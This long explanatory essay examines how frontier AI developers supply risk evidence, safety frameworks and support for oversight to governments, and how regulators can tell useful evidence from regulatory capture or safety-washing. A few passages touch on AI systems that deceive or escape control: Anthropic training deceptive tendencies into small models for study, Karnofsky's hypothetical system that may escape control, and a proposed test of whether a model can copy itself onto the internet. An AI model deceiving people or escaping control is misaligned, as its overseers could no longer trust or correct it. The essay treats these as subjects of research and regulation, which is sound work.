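# Frontier AI developers as suppliers of risk evidence and standards to regulators

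## What AI developers supply to governments, and why

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Besides selling their models, they tell governments how dangerous the models are, draft safety rules, and support oversight that would apply to their competitors as well as themselves. Governments accept this help because developers know things about their models that governments do not. Some observers regard it as a service nobody else can perform. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, or safety-washing, in which a company presents its conduct as safer than it is.

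### The information problem

The developer is the first to see what a new model can do. It owns the computing power, employs the people who know how to test the model, and decides whether to share the results. According to Anthropic's strategy essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, prioritized safety research over public release, and began deploying the model only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Until then, a regulator who wanted to know what Claude could do would have had to ask Anthropic. The company also generally does not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. That is a respectable reason to withhold research, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company is acting on it or on a bad one.

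*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Its example is the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The paper also lists what a developer could report: current and planned training runs, safety test results, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and failures of internal safeguards. Outsiders can observe very little of this. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two co-authors were on its staff, so the academic case for reporting came partly from a developer.

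Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Many of these tests measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model's help than without it. The result depends heavily on the tester's choices. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will look harmless unless the tester removes the refusals, and a tester who makes only a half-hearted attempt to draw out an ability may miss it. The result also depends on the baseline. Under its rules, OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, and the same help might look negligible compared with what last year's models offered.

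OpenAI's baseline comes from its safety framework, the company's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published such a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions for halting development. The developer sets the thresholds and usually also runs the tests and judges the results.

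### The government's own testers

Two governments have set up bodies to examine frontier AI themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about its work use the name CAISI.

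CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI tests models before and after release, and by that May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't interfere with testing, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

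The US government has much more access to frontier models than legal power to demand it. A government spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements as memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a release. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the government their safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Under a 2026 order, the administration asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration settled the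 testing framework in August but had still not published the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Kolt and colleagues name four qualities that a government body needs to receive such information: the ability to keep secrets, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. CAISI has some of the first two. Its independence came into doubt in the autumn of 2026. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In November staff were reporting informally to a White House office, and the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *AP sources*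 (2026) and by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The end of publication matters most here, because outsiders can no longer compare a developer's account of its model with the government's and have to trust both.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government's science and technology department. Its access to models grew out of a 2023 promise by several developers to give the UK government "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. NIST announced that the institute and its US counterpart at NIST have also jointly tested a model before its release.

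Neither body needs a developer's consent to examine a model that anyone can download, and CAISI has evaluated several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These arrangements depend entirely on the developer's consent for the closed models of the leading American companies.

### Three kinds of supply

What developers give to governments falls into three kinds, and they call for different checks.

First, developers supply governments with evidence of danger. OpenAI reported that its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, enough to reach the "medium" level on the company's own risk scale. It later reported that a version of its deep research tool, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. An outsider can check such a finding only by repeating the test on the same version of the model. Reporting that a model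 is dangerous also implies that it is capable, which makes these findings awkward to interpret as confessions.

Developers also supply draft standards, such as safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and California's Senate Bill 53 then required large developers to write, publish and follow one. Anyone can read a draft standard, but it is harder to see what it leaves out or how closely it matches the existing practices of the company that wrote it.

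The remaining kind is support for monitoring that also binds competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal legislation that would include embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators, so the law would require less new effort from it than from a rival starting from nothing. One would expect the same proposal from a company that went first out of conviction and from one that wanted to burden its rivals, so Anthropic's motive cannot be inferred from the proposal alone.

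### The argument for a cautious developer

Why would a company that thinks its product might be catastrophic build it, and then help governments restrain it? Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked on this question in 2022 and 2023. He called it the deployment problem, meaning what a careful company should do with very powerful AI when others are close behind. He had a personal interest in the subject, since his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which he disclosed. He later joined Anthropic himself. The argument below combines his work with statements by Anthropic and Amodei.

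1. Companies may soon build AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and nobody can yet tell reliably whether such a system is safe.
2. If a cautious developer holds back, less cautious developers will build these systems anyway.
3. Containing the danger takes rules and monitoring that cover every developer, and in the end only governments can enforce them.
4. Governments need evidence of danger and workable tests, and producing these requires frontier models.
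5. A developer at the frontier gains influence over governments and rivals, and will use it to obtain strong rules.
6. The safety gained in this way outweighs the danger added by one more fast-moving developer.

Therefore a cautious developer should stay at the frontier and supply governments with evidence, draft standards and support for monitoring.

Karnofsky compared the first two steps to a race through a minefield in which one explosion endangers all the runners. He imagined a company, Magma, about a year from building AI that could transform the world. Magma's own system may escape control if it goes ahead, but if it stops, a less careful company may cause the same disaster. He argued that Magma should therefore work on making its systems safe, guard them against theft, look for deals that ease the pressure to race, and produce what he called public goods, above all evidence about how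 large the danger is. He also imagined a monitoring body that tracks AI projects and can censure dangerous ones or, with legal backing, shut them down.

Karnofsky had written earlier that most people pushing AI forward do not share the worry about its risks. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he rejected the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. If he is right, a pact among willing companies would leave out the ones that matter most. Those companies would have to be persuaded by evidence or compelled by law, which is the argument for involving governments.

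Karnofsky expected the third step to happen gradually. A few leading companies would adopt a rough voluntary standard, and refusing to adopt it would start to look odd to recruits and customers. Governments, which tend to copy what already works, would then write it into law and hire the people who developed it. He conceded that early standards would be easy to game and might slow the careful companies while the careless ones overtook them. He also allowed that some companies would sign up because they thought regulation was inevitable and wanted it to follow methods they already knew.

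Anthropic's *Core views* essay supplies most of the fourth step. It describes three scenarios that differ in how hard AI safety turns out to be. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but can be avoided with substantial effort. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's task would be to gather as much evidence of this as it can and "to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions" can prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence, since the worst problems might not appear in small ones. It also warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

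This is a good reason for somebody to test frontier models, but a weaker one for a cautious company to build them. Anthropic's own programme included training deceptive tendencies into small, harmless models to study them. CAISI's evaluations suggest that outsiders can do a good deal of testing when developers share their models. Anthropic replied that the deepest work, such as tracing a model's internal computations, needs more access than an ordinary customer gets and requires building the systems in-house. That is plausible for research into how models work, but less so for finding out what a model can do, which is usually a regulator's first question.

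The sixth step concerns the downside of taking part, about which Amodei has been fairly candid. He argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy one company's responsible conduct. He says this works through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Karnofsky had thought a careful company could keep that acceleration small by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors had. By 2026 Amodei was writing that Anthropic had given up chunks of its "commercial lead", which implies that it had been ahead of its competitors commercially.

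Taking part in frontier AI development lowers the total risk only if *s* + *qr* > *a*, where *a* is the risk the developer adds by speeding up the field, *s* is the risk its technical safety work removes, *r* is the risk a strong rule would remove, and *q* is the amount by which the developer's influence raises the chance of getting that rule. The developer starts adding risk as soon as it pushes the field forward, but the rule reduces risk only if it passes.

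The fifth step is that being at the frontier gives a company influence, which it then uses to push for strong rules. This is the weakest step, because so much depends on *q*. Amodei's evidence is his own account of what other companies did about hiring, but a practice that spreads through the labour market is not a law. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, his notes on the *Core views* essay, that the essay did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of which favour acceleration, or explain how the company would relate to governments. Karnofsky raised a similar concern, that a company can almost always argue that it must move fast and raise money now to stay relevant and do good later. He knew of no failsafe way to tell from outside whether its leaders meant it.

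In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky (2023) also wrote that companies generally should not try to make governments pay more attention to AI, although good relations with policymakers could be useful. He worried that hype would lead people to conclude that AI is powerful and frightening, and that they had better be the ones to build it. For companies that claim to act for humanity's benefit, he suggested asking whether the wish to "commercialize successfully" would justify the same decision.

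That question is hard to answer from essays, so the test of the fifth step is how these companies acted between 2023 and 2026, when legislators and officials presented them with specific rules. The rules had thresholds, penalties and deadlines, and the companies had to decide whether to use their influence to strengthen or weaken them.

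## How to tell useful evidence from regulatory capture

A developer that tells a government the truth about a dangerous model may also profit from the rule that follows, so its profit doesn't show whether it has captured the regulator. Scholars have debated how to identify capture since the 1950s, mostly by studying railways, airlines and banks, and their definitions apply fairly well to AI companies. Economists also have theories about when to believe someone who has a stake in the answer.

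### What counts as capture

The best-known account of industry influence on regulation is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". In his account, an industry with enough political power will ask the state for subsidies, control over new entrants, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices. Stigler thought that control over entry was usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but readers have identified the idea with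 him ever since.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. A few large companies collect most of the benefit of a badly designed technology law, while everyone else shares the cost in amounts too small to fight over. Dickinson expects the large companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law, such as fraud and negligence law.

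Stigler also proposed a method, which was to work out the true purpose of a rule from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method. Every rule shifts money from somebody to somebody else, so a search for winners will always find some. They define regulatory capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

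- state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss's reading of a famous letter shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision that was almost entirely nominal, and that with age it would come to see things the railroads' way. Later writers quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one observer with a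 stake in the outcome expected them to. Similarly, a leaked memo or a candid remark by an AI executive may establish intent, but it does not show whether that intent changed any rule.

The standard is harder to apply to AI than to railroads. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested reading the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture means departing from what the statute intended. Most of the AI rules in dispute since 2023 were still bills, with no earlier statute to depart from. The nearest substitute is to compare a bill's text before and after a company lobbied on it, but a change may not show capture, because the first draft may simply have been worse. Carpenter and Moss concede that their test will miss some real capture because intent is hard to document. Using a looser test, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counted 249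 cases that fit patterns of capture in 100 articles about AI policy.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a rule less beneficial but the public is still better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. Rejecting an AI bill because a company influenced it, as critics often suggest, would leave the public worse off if the capture is weak.

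### Keeping rivals out and weakening the rules

Stigler worried about rules that keep new firms out of an industry. An AI licence that only a company with a large legal department could obtain would be an example. Carpenter and Moss think that in most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades, firms instead got regulators to relax rules, enforce them weakly or give up jurisdiction. They call this corrosive capture. One of its tools is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

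The two kinds of capture should draw support from different groups of companies. Carpenter and Moss note that firms can agree on a message of deregulation more easily than on barriers to entry, since lower costs help nearly all of them and a barrier helps some at the expense of others. An attempt at corrosive capture should therefore come from trade associations and several large developers together. An attempt to keep rivals out should split the industry, with one or two companies supporting the rule and their competitors opposing it. A single developer can try both by supporting a burdensome federal law that also preempts stricter state laws.

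Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, defined as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The paper describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably create and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. Its warning that AI safety is susceptible to capture is a good one, because few companies build frontier models and they know much that officials do not. Showing that a particular AI law is captured would still require the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

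Supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself is called raising rivals' costs. Stigler's study of trucking gives a clear example from the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads and the railroads fought back through state limits on truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Concern for road surfaces could not explain that difference. Stigler found that, across the 48 states, weight limits were stricter where the average rail haul was short and trucks therefore threatened the railroads most.

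Few cases are this clear, because most rules that burden rivals also have a public purpose. Bruce Yandle named this mixture in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, and was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists.

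Yandle's story fits a frontier developer awkwardly because the same company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Its founders may sincerely fear the technology while its sales staff would welcome a rule that slows competitors. The story also explains only how a law gains support, not whether it works. A Sunday closing law might reduce drinking or merely shift it to bootleggers, and one would have to measure drinking to find out.

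### Capture by information

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described information capture, which is control over a regulator gained through the volume and technical complexity of the information supplied to it. It does not require bribes or sympathetic officials. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and commenters have no obligation to be brief. Well-funded companies can keep sending letters, technical memoranda and petitions, and requesting meetings. This wears down agency staff, and groups with less money drop out because they cannot afford to read the record, let alone answer it.

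Wagner holds that capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because they require intent. The difference matters in practice because a sincere developer that sends a government hundreds of pages of test results may still leave officials dependent on its categories and its choice of tests, and proof of its good faith would not reduce that dependence.

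Frontier AI has so far suffered at least as much from the opposite problem, the shortage of information that Kolt and colleagues described. A regulator can have both problems at once if it receives plenty of documents about the tests a company ran and nothing about the tests the company decided not to run. Companies' written comments may matter less than Wagner's account suggests. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture in US AI policy.

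### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting conduct as safer, or more motivated by safety, than it is. A company may exaggerate what a practice achieves, for instance by describing a weak filter as a strong one. It may also give a false reason for a practice that works, for instance by saying it withheld a model to protect the public when its reasons were commercial. Outsiders can often test what a practice achieves but rarely the motive behind it, so an accusation of safety-washing is much stronger when it concerns effects.

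In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety. They tested many language models on standard capability benchmarks, combined each model's results into one score, and measured how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly. A developer could report a better result on such a benchmark every year by training larger models, without doing any safety work. Every number in its report might be accurate, but the choice of benchmark would be misleading. A regulator could detect this by asking how much of the improvement remains after controlling for capability.

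*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues more broadly that companies can use technical measures to avoid existing law or to change future law, a distinction it takes from the legal scholar Tim Wu. In its account, encryption and synthetic data can help a company avoid privacy and copyright rules, while model evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases can steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The paper argues that evaluations can do this partly because the science behind them is immature. It quotes OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 describing that science as "nascent" or in its "nascency", which Anthropic gave as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early.

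That argument for delay may well be correct, since a legislature that wrote 2023's tests into law would have had to rewrite them soon afterwards. But a developer that controls access to its models also has some control over how fast the science matures, and can cite slow progress as a reason to wait. Yew and Judge say that the techniques may work as advertised. They show that safety tools can serve a company's legal interests, but not that a company built them for that purpose or that a law became weaker as a result.

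### When to believe an interested party

Two papers in economic theory explain how much a regulator can learn from someone who wants a particular decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, covers the case in which the informed party can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the rule to match the danger. The developer knows the danger and always wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the regulator would want, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals.

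If the regulator took every report at face value, the developer would add 0.1 to the truth each time. The regulator would learn to subtract it, the developer would add more, and precise reports would become worthless. Cruder reports can still be informative. In the most informative equilibrium, the developer reports "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the regulator responds with a strictness of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the developer would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. Unverifiable reports become less informative as the gap between the two parties' preferred strictness grows, and once the gap reaches 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from them.

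Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), considered reports that a regulator can verify, so that a developer can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A sceptical regulator assumes the worst about anything missing. A developer with moderately good results therefore publishes them to avoid being mistaken for one with bad results. Developers with successively worse results then face the same pressure, until nearly all of them disclose. This works only if the regulator knows which facts the developer holds and which decision it favours. An official who does not know that a test took place cannot infer anything from the missing results. Milgrom and Roberts showed that when the regulator is less sophisticated, competition between parties with opposed interests can bring out the facts instead. Wagner, writing from a legal perspective, similarly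 proposes that agencies set the dominant companies against one another.

The regulator's own policy preferences can also affect the quality of the evidence it receives. In Tai's model in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, these preferences allow an agency to get better information from an outsider than a political leader could. The same might be true of AI, since a developer seeking lenient treatment would have to bring stronger evidence to a sceptical testing body than to a friendly politician.

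A worked example shows how much depends on false alarms. Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 300 are dangerous, so that a regulator's starting belief about any one of them is 0.3. The developer warns about 90% of the dangerous ones, which makes 270 true warnings. If it also warns about 10% of the 700 safe models, it adds 70 false ones. A regulator who hears a warning should then believe that the model is dangerous with probability 270/340, or about 0.79. If the developer warns about 60% of the safe models, perhaps because alarming announcements attract investors, it adds 420 false warnings and the figure falls to 270/690, or about 0.39. In general,

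odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (warning rate for dangerous models ÷ warning rate for safe models).

The warning multiplies the odds by 9 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second, even though the dangerous models are the same in both and the developer is equally diligent about them.

Now add an outside test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

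| What the regulator learns | Developer gives false warnings for 10% of safe models | Developer gives false warnings for 60% of safe models |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A warning alone | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| A warning, and the outside test finds danger | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| A warning, but the outside test finds none | 0.46 | 0.13 |

The outside test is most useful where the developer is least reliable. There it raises the belief from 0.39 to 0.84 or lowers it to 0.13, and the regulator can act on either result. These figures hold only if the tester's errors are independent of the developer's. A tester who uses the developer's questions on a version of the model that the developer prepared may repeat the developer's errors. If the outside test always reproduced the developer's result, the belief would stay at 0.39.

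A regulator without an independent test can look for a costly signal, an act that is believable because an insincere developer would find it too expensive. Statements cost a developer almost nothing, but keeping a finished product off the market can cost a great deal, so a developer would seldom do it to warn about a safe model. The signal is credible only if an insincere company would also bear that cost. A company that lacks the computing capacity to serve a new model loses little by holding it back, and one that attracts customers through the publicity may gain more than it loses. The regulator therefore needs to estimate what a warning cost the developer, because a warning against the developer's own interest deserves more belief than one that serves it.

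### Who pays for the rule

The cost of a rule matters because it can reveal a motive to burden rivals. Suppose a safety law requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on testing, documentation and audits. That is 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but 50% for one with $20 million, which would probably have to close or merge. The large developer might support such a law even if it had no interest in safety.

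This pattern is familiar from other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and that the cost of the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do good on balance, though a heavy burden on small firms counts against them.

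An exemption for companies below, say, $100 million in revenue removes the effect in the example. The small developer pays nothing, the large one still pays its 2%, and the law slightly favours the newcomer. A developer that supports such a law cannot be using compliance costs to drive out start-ups, but it may still gain on rivals of its own size. Suppose two companies each earn $500 million and the required work costs $10 million a year. If one already spends $8 million of that, the law costs it another $2 million and its competitor the full $10 million. Among frontier developers, this head start is often a more plausible advantage than the harm to start-ups that critics alleging regulatory capture tend to discuss.

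Exemptions for smaller firms can also become outdated. Many proposals apply only to models above a technical threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the frontier moves so quickly that a fixed threshold will come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He prefers to regulate the company and all its models together. A legislature could also raise the threshold regularly, but this would require it to keep the issue on its agenda and large companies not to object.

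### Two precedents

The chemical company DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and for much of the following decade DuPont disputed the case for limits. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol a year later. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. DuPont had a commercial motive, because it was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them at higher prices once CFCs were gone. This still wasn't regulatory capture, because the policy moved towards the public interest. Governments also did not have to rely on DuPont for the science, because the British Antarctic Survey had reported the ozone hole in 1985 and government and university scientists measured the damage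 themselves.

Philip Morris is a harder case. It sold about half the cigarettes in the United States when it supported the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its main competitors opposed the law, while the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups supported it, much as Yandle would have predicted. Limits on advertising make it harder for a small brand to take smokers from Philip Morris's Marlboro. Most new products needed the agency's permission, but those on sale by February 2007 could stay. Congress also barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright or reducing their nicotine to zero, which protected the whole industry.

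These provisions look like the work of an industry protecting itself, and Philip Morris had lobbied for the law for years. But the agency previously had no such authority, so the public probably still gained, which would make this weak capture at most. The company's record as a source of evidence was far worse. In 2006 a federal judge had found that it and other tobacco companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking. A legislator could sensibly accept Philip Morris's support for the bill and refuse to trust its medical claims.

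DuPont and Philip Morris both stood to profit from the rules they supported, and the results differed because of what outsiders knew and what the final texts contained. The same facts are worth establishing whenever an AI developer helps to make a rule:

1. What did the developer supply? A developer may be reliable about a test result and self-serving about a draft standard or a bill.
2. Who could check it? The answer depends on whether outsiders had access to the same model, chose their own tests and could publish an unwelcome result.
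3. Who pays? This includes the cost to small companies after any exemption, the cost to large rivals that start from further behind, and whatever the developer itself gave up.
4. What changed in the law? A developer that lobbied hard and failed has captured nothing, and one that obtained a small amendment to a definition may have changed a great deal.

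## The 2023 warnings to the US Congress and later tests of biological risk

In 2023 the heads of two frontier developers told a US Senate subcommittee, under oath, that their industry needed regulation. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for an agency that would license powerful models. In July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI might soon enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Congress enacted neither man's proposals. Amodei gave a timeframe for his prediction, and researchers have since run trials that bear on it.

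### Altman's request for a licence

At the hearing on 16 May, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to propose two or three reforms in plain English. Altman named three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) for Tech Policy Press. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass dangerous-capability evaluations before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

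Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should be set. Altman said the amount of computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but capability would be more accurate. He suggested licensing models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He wanted to spare start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, and said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers.

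With that exemption, the small companies of 2023 would not have needed a licence. But an agency would still have controlled entry to the frontier, which Stigler thought was the favour industries valued most. A start-up would have needed a licence just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI would also have been at risk, since Altman agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, supported a safety review before release but warned of regulatory capture, with rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that the industries agencies regulate usually end up controlling them, and preferred to let injured people sue.

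The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of an agency. That September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework for legislation that included licensing, but it never became law. OpenAI was meanwhile lobbying in Brussels for lighter treatment under the EU's AI Act. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier position. His change of tone makes it harder to see his licensing proposal as either a settled plan to exclude competitors or a settled conviction about safety.

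### Amodei's warning about biology

On 25 July, Amodei asked the same subcommittee to focus on dangers two to three years away. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialized knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. They found that current models could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. When senators asked for recommendations at the end of the hearing, he told them to aim for 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

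Senators could check very little of this because Anthropic had not published the study and Amodei described it only in outline. He offered to brief any senator privately, and said that the government officials and research institutes already briefed had all found the results disquieting. Anthropic posted a public summary the next day that described more than 150 hours of work with experts but included no scores or comparison group.

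Secrecy was reasonable, because a list of the steps that a model can supply would be useful to an attacker. But the senators could not test the evidence from a briefing alone. They would have needed the same model without its safeguards, a set of questions and their own biologists. The other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, shared Amodei's sense of urgency, but both were computer scientists, not biologists. The senators were therefore close to the situation that Crawford and Sobel described, because they had a report they could not verify from someone whose policy preference they knew. They could reasonably conclude from it that the danger was serious, but not that it would arrive in 2025.

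Amodei wanted Congress to require every new model to pass safety tests during training and before release, and suggested NIST as the overseer. He said this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that the slowdown might be necessary. The rule would have applied to Anthropic, which had released Claude 2 that month, but it would probably have hurt OpenAI more because OpenAI had the leading model. Amodei's support was therefore not particularly strong evidence of his sincerity.

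### From voluntary promises to a reporting rule

Four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised internal and external testing of new models before release, including for biological and cyber risks. They also promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on sale. They set no pass mark for the tests and carried no penalty, and Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable" at the July hearing. In his written testimony, Amodei said that legislation could go further by mandating the tests and requiring models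 to pass them.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that the government can use to demand information from industry. Developers of models above the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, or the lower one for biological models, had to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their safety-test results. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, the danger that Amodei had described in July. But during that period a company that had run no such test had no such results to report, and the order set no level of danger at which a model had to stay off the market.

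The order placed little burden on the industry. Its general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the threshold covered no model known to exist when Biden signed the order. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest open model of 2024, which was also below it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The testing body now called CAISI continued to operate after the revocation.

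### The charge that fear served the large companies

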